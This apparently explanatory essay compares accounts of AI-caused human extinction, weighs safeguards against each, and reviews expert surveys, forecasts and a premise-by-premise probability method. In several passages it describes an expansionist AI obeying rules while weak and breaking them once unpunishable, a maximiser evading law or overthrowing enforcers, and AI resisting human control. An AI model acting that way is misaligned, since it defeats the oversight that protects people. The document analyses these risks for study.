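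Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios written by experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Most of these answers chose threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43 per cent of cases. This inconsistency is a good reason not to rely on a model's advice in a crisis, but it doesn't show how often a government would follow that advice.

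Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary announced that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to involve humans in all military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

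The RAND team found that even an all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors. In the war Critch and Tsimerman describe, almost everyone dies because the armies can keep fighting without people. Those armies would need automated mines, factories and power stations, as would an expansionist AI.

### Deliberate misuse

In accounts of misuse, the AI does what its users ask, and the users want to kill. Critch and Tsimerman give two examples. In the first, robotics companies fight their own governments, and a desperate company releases a weapon, hoping to protect its staff and gain bargaining power. The bargaining fails and most people die. In the second, a small group wants everyone dead and uses simulations to rehearse its attack.

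The argument for taking misuse seriously is that attack plans have many steps, any of which can go wrong, and AI could help people find the mistakes in advance. It is easier to see how this could cause a catastrophe than extinction. To kill everyone, a small group would have to keep attacking survivors after society had collapsed, which would be very difficult unless its machines could carry on without help.

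### The accounts compared

The entries for speed and for what survives are rough judgements, since most of these accounts leave them open.

| Account | Misaligned goals needed? | Must one AI dominate? | Does anyone intend the deaths? | Speed | Animals and the biosphere | Likely first warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansionist AI | Yes, indifferent and unbounded | Yes, or a cooperating group | Not necessarily | Years to decades after a takeover | Destroyed | Overreach in tests, or none if the AI hides it |
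| Machine economy | No | No | No | Years to decades | Largely destroyed if growth continues | Farmland lost to machines, dearer food |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | No | Probably decades | Could survive | Less income from work, laws that people can't follow |
| Many systems with the wrong measures | Yes, but they can be bounded | No | Not at first | Slow decline, perhaps then a sudden breakdown | Depends on who wins | Small failures |
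| Automated war | No | No | Yes, at least of enemies | Fast once it starts | Badly damaged, but much survives | An arms race, and less time for human decisions |
| Deliberate misuse | No | No | Yes | Fast | Mostly survive if people are the target | Threats or preparations, or none |

The accounts differ in how useful their warning signs would be. Anyone can see a field turn into a solar farm, and Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as AI's share of the economy and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Failures of individual systems are a less dependable warning. Christiano notes that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one, and so may be unable to agree on expensive precautions before a failure they can't recover from.

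### Which accounts end in extinction?

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment each need a separate argument, since evidence for one does not establish another. In an irreversible collapse, some people survive but can never regain what they need for a viable civilisation. In permanent disempowerment, people lose their influence over the future and have no realistic way to get it back, even if they are healthy and rich.

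Each outcome also requires a different explanation. An account of extinction has to explain why people scattered across the planet could not adapt. An account of irreversible collapse has to explain why survivors would never rebuild, since those who had failed to do so by some date might still succeed later. An account of permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose the power to take back decisions they had delegated, since people often delegate decisions without losing that power.

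By this standard, gradual disempowerment and the first part of Christiano's account are mainly arguments for disempowerment, and Kasirzadeh's is an argument for collapse. War and misuse could kill billions of people, but neither easily explains how the last few thousand would die. The expansionist scenario and the machine economy do explain this, because industry takes away the places where those people could live. This is the expansionist scenario's main advantage as an explanation of extinction, but it requires a stronger assumption about the machine's goals.

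Disempowerment could still be a step towards extinction. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, argues that past genocides show how easily whoever controls a population can kill it. This doesn't explain why an AI in control would want to kill people or would let them die, and the same questions arise for an expansionist AI.

### Competition can replace an unbounded goal

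The accounts also overlap. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* groups a sudden takeover by one AI and a gradual transfer of control to many under one "extinction doctrine". A war could lead governments to hand their factories to AI, and a person could misuse an AI by telling it to expand. The expansionist scenario is most closely connected to ordinary competition, because competition can produce unlimited growth even if every machine has a modest goal.

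Suppose that two AI-run companies together use as much power as humanity does today, and that each wants only 10 per cent more generating capacity than the other. Every three months, whichever is behind builds enough to get ahead, so their capacity grows by 10 per cent a quarter. After about 17 years it is nearly 600 times what it was, and if the power comes from nuclear plants, the waste heat could collapse biodiversity worldwide. Neither company has an unbounded goal, and either would stop building if the other closed down.

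The physical result is the same as with a paperclip maximiser, but this race is easier to stop. A law that froze both companies at equal size would leave neither worse off, because each cares only about its lead and neither can keep one for long. The same law would prevent a paperclip maximiser from making almost all the paperclips it otherwise could, so the maximiser would have a strong reason to evade the law or overthrow whoever enforced it.

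### Safeguards that work against one account and not another

Critch and Tsimerman think each kind of omnicide requires different preventive measures. Making every AI system do what its owner intends would prevent the expansionist scenario, unless an owner wanted unlimited expansion. It would also address most of Christiano's worries. But it would not stop a race between companies or a war between states, and it could help a murderous user by making their AI follow instructions more reliably.

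Limits on land and energy use would protect people against a machine economy for as long as governments could enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures that would work the same way, such as taxing AI revenue, restricting what AI systems may own and requiring human oversight of important decisions. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, because each limit sacrifices some profit, which gives companies and countries a reason to avoid it. An expansionist AI might obey all these rules while it was weak and break them once nobody could punish it.

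Human control of nuclear launches reduces the risk of an automated war but does little against an AI that gains power through business and persuasion. Vermeer, in Scientific American, recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases and better surveillance for pandemics. These measures would help against both human and AI attackers, and early detection of a pandemic might disrupt both the Sable and *AI 2027* scenarios. They would not prevent an AI from outbidding people for farmland.

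The expansionist scenario depends on a superintelligent machine, so a worldwide ban on superintelligence would prevent it. Gradual disempowerment could continue under the ban, since Kulveit and colleagues argue that it needs no sudden jump in AI capabilities. Systems that were merely cheaper than human workers might be enough.

Some safeguards could make another danger worse. Critch and Tsimerman point out that someone must have the power to prevent omnicide, whether one authority holds that power or many people share it. A single authority strong enough to shut down any AI project in the world could stop an expansionist AI early. But any government, faction or AI that wanted to rule would have reason to seize control of that authority, and people might find it very hard to remove.

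## How likely do experts think it is?

Surveys and forecasts rarely cover expansionist AI specifically. Most cover human extinction caused by any kind of AI, and many also count other disasters. Hardly any cover animals. Two people who give a probability of 10 per cent may therefore be talking about different events.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues answered it. Each received one of the first three questions below at random, and nearly everyone answered the fourth. The figures come from the paper and its first version (2024).

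| What is the chance that... | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome? | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years? | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| AI that beats people at every task has an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction? | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

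The second question comes closest to this scenario, but it also covers futures in which everyone survives but is disempowered. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the second probability can't be higher than the first, yet its median is twice as high. Rounding probably explains part of the gap, since people tend to answer 5% or 10% and the means are closer. Naming a cause may also have raised the estimates by making the outcome easier to imagine.

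The researchers were less convinced that AI would seek power. They rated how likely some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. Taking "actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance.

Only 15 per cent of those invited took part, so critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that people who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent. That is a good response to the concern about bias, but it also means many of the estimates came from people who had hardly considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety.

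Wording had a much larger effect in a related study that Grace and colleagues cite, in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before a public debate at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was between 40 and 60 per cent.

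AI Impacts ran another round of its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the first question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 per cent for the human researchers. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because they learned from much of the same text, probably including the published surveys.

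### The forecasting tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to forecast threats to humanity, exchange arguments and revise their answers. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics a few years ahead. Grace and colleagues report that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent.

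These figures include war and misuse but not disempowerment, because the tournament counted humanity as extinct only if fewer than 5,000 people remained. The same groups gave medians of 2.13 and 12 per cent for AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Both groups therefore thought that most catastrophes of that size would leave survivors, as the RAND team later concluded about the ones it studied.

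The participants underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with events up to mid-2025. On four tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. For AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

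The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which may have led them to underestimate the risk of extinction too. When the organisers asked them to assume that very advanced AI would arrive by 2070, their median estimate rose roughly fourfold, to about 1 per cent. That is still well below the experts' 3 per cent, so expecting slower progress explains only part of the difference. The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions, which covered other subjects besides AI, and beliefs about long-term risk.

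The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates, from May and June 2026. Experts forecast the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median forecast was 2 per cent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10 per cent if it progresses so fast that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These figures include catastrophes that some people survive, so the chance of extinction would be lower. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction was roughly a quarter of their median for catastrophe. If the same ratio applied here, the higher figure would imply a 2.5 per cent chance of extinction.

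### What people in the industry say

Some people who build AI give much higher figures. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). That is more than three times what the tournament's AI experts gave for the rest of the century. Hubinger judged current models low-risk.

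Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent, as quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). That event is vaguer than the elimination of all sentient life and would include a collapse that left billions of people alive.

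*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of AI "doom" that range from below 0.01 per cent, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Christiano's estimate is 46 per cent and Yudkowsky's is above 95. According to the paper, "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe, so the estimates aren't directly comparable. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind today's AI, says 10 to 20 per cent, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* quotes him as saying that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

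People who work at AI companies know about unreleased models and private test results, which is a reason to take their concern seriously. But they have no special knowledge of how a superintelligence would treat the people it had defeated. Their jobs may also bias them toward overstating or understating the risk, since a company can gain from seeming powerful or from seeming safe.

### Four ways to survive

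A single number hides the reasons behind it. Cappelen and colleagues therefore split the question into parts. Their argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Each premise could fail in two main ways, which gives four "survival stories":

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI powerful enough.
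- **Alignment:** powerful AI systems have goals that prevent them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Cappelen and colleagues see a serious obstacle to each of four ways humanity could survive advanced AI. Technical limits might halt AI progress, but AI has improved quickly and investors are funding further progress. A ban might halt it, but anyone who broke the ban could gain an advantage over those who obeyed it. AI systems might have no goals that lead them to destroy humanity, but they may compete with people for resources and resist human control. People might be able to detect and disable dangerous systems, but this oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small yearly risks add up.

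Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the method multiplies the chance that each fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. One imaginary person in the paper, the "alignment fan", gives the four stories a 10, 20, 50 and 40 per cent chance of success:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22 per cent

If this person were 80 per cent confident in oversight instead of 40, the result would fall to 7 per cent. A given increase in confidence lowers the result more where success already looks likely. Ten more percentage points for alignment would lower it from 21.6 to 17.3 per cent, while ten more for a technical plateau would lower it only to 19.2.

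Someone who gives each of the four survival stories a 10 per cent chance gets a 66 per cent probability that humanity is destroyed. That probability falls to about 6 per cent if each story has a 50 per cent chance, and to one in 10,000 if each has a 90 per cent chance. Cappelen and colleagues think a probability below 5 per cent is hard to justify. To keep it to 5 per cent or less, even a person who is 80 per cent sure of a plateau must be at least 75 per cent sure that alignment or oversight will work if the plateau fails.

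The method makes optimists explain what they expect to save humanity. But its result is not a probability of extinction, because "destroyed" here includes a drastic, lasting fall in population and a loss of meaningful choice, over a few thousand years. The result also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. With the same knowledge of AI, a person who answers "50 per cent" whenever they are unsure gets about 6 per cent from four steps and less than 2 per cent from six.

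### The six premises with numbers

The same method works for the expansion scenario. The inputs below are illustrative, not published estimates. Each assumes that the earlier premises are true, so Christiano's suspicion that an AI would care slightly about people counts against premise 2. Premise 5 covers only other reasons for sparing them, such as their labour.

| Premise | Pessimist | Sceptic | Sceptic's result with the pessimist's figure for this premise |
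|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Resources serve almost any goal | 99% | 90% | 0.08% |
| 2. The AI's goals are indifferent and unbounded | 60% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 3. It gains power that nobody can check | 80% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 4. Expansion on that scale is lethal | 95% | 80% | 0.09% |
| 5. Nothing makes it worthwhile to spare anyone | 95% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 6. The same holds for every sentient being | 90% | 50% | 0.14% |
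| **All six** | **39%** | **0.08%** | |

The pessimist's result is about 500 times the sceptic's. Premise 2 contributes most to this gap, because the pessimist's figure for it is 20 times the sceptic's. If the pessimist accepted the sceptic's figure for that premise alone, the result would fall from 39 per cent to about 2 per cent. Different inputs could make another premise matter most, but a wide gap on premise 2 is realistic because tests of existing models have not settled whether it is true.

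The surveys cover only humans, so a fair comparison leaves out premise 6. Without it, the pessimist's estimates give a 43 per cent chance of human extinction by this route, and the sceptic's give 0.15 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives a misleading answer if people ignore the connections between them. Suppose someone thinks that either the pessimist or the sceptic is right about everything, and gives each an even chance. They should average the two final results, which gives 19 per cent. If they instead average the two figures for each premise and multiply those averages, they get less than 7 per cent. The second method wrongly treats the premises as independent, even though the pessimist, if right about one, is right about them all.

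One premise can also make another less likely. An AI with a crude, unlimited drive for resources might reveal it early and lose its chance of gaining power. Someone who estimated premises 2 and 3 separately would then overestimate their combined probability.

The calculation also covers only one route to human extinction. If war, misuse and the other routes together had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing it, the sceptic's total estimate would be about 5.1 per cent. The sceptic could agree with the median AI researcher about the overall danger and still think the expansion scenario very unlikely.

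### Where optimists and pessimists part

*Why They Disagree* looks for where optimists' and pessimists' reasoning diverges. Koçak, Puranam and Truong used several language models to extract arguments from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions on existential risk. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain even if the two speakers agreed on everything else.

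About 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about what would cause what, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts and only 11 per cent about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree that extinction would be unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and expects good AI systems to counter bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance after a failure.

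The researchers describe the central dispute as design versus emergence. Many optimists argue that people design AI and can leave out the drives that evolution gave animals, which rejects premise 2. Many pessimists argue that training produces goals and abilities nobody planned, and that technology is outpacing human oversight, which supports premises 2 and 3. The podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts. The software was meant to fill in unstated premises, but it may have missed some conflicts over values because people often leave their values unstated.

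Evidence could in principle settle disagreements about causes and forecasts, but it may arrive slowly. *Why They Disagree* cites an earlier project in which worried experts and sceptical forecasters discussed AI risk for months and hardly changed their views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. They looked for questions that events could answer by 2030, but the answer to one of the most useful would, on average, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The groups were much closer on whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. The worried group put the chance at 40 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 30 per cent.
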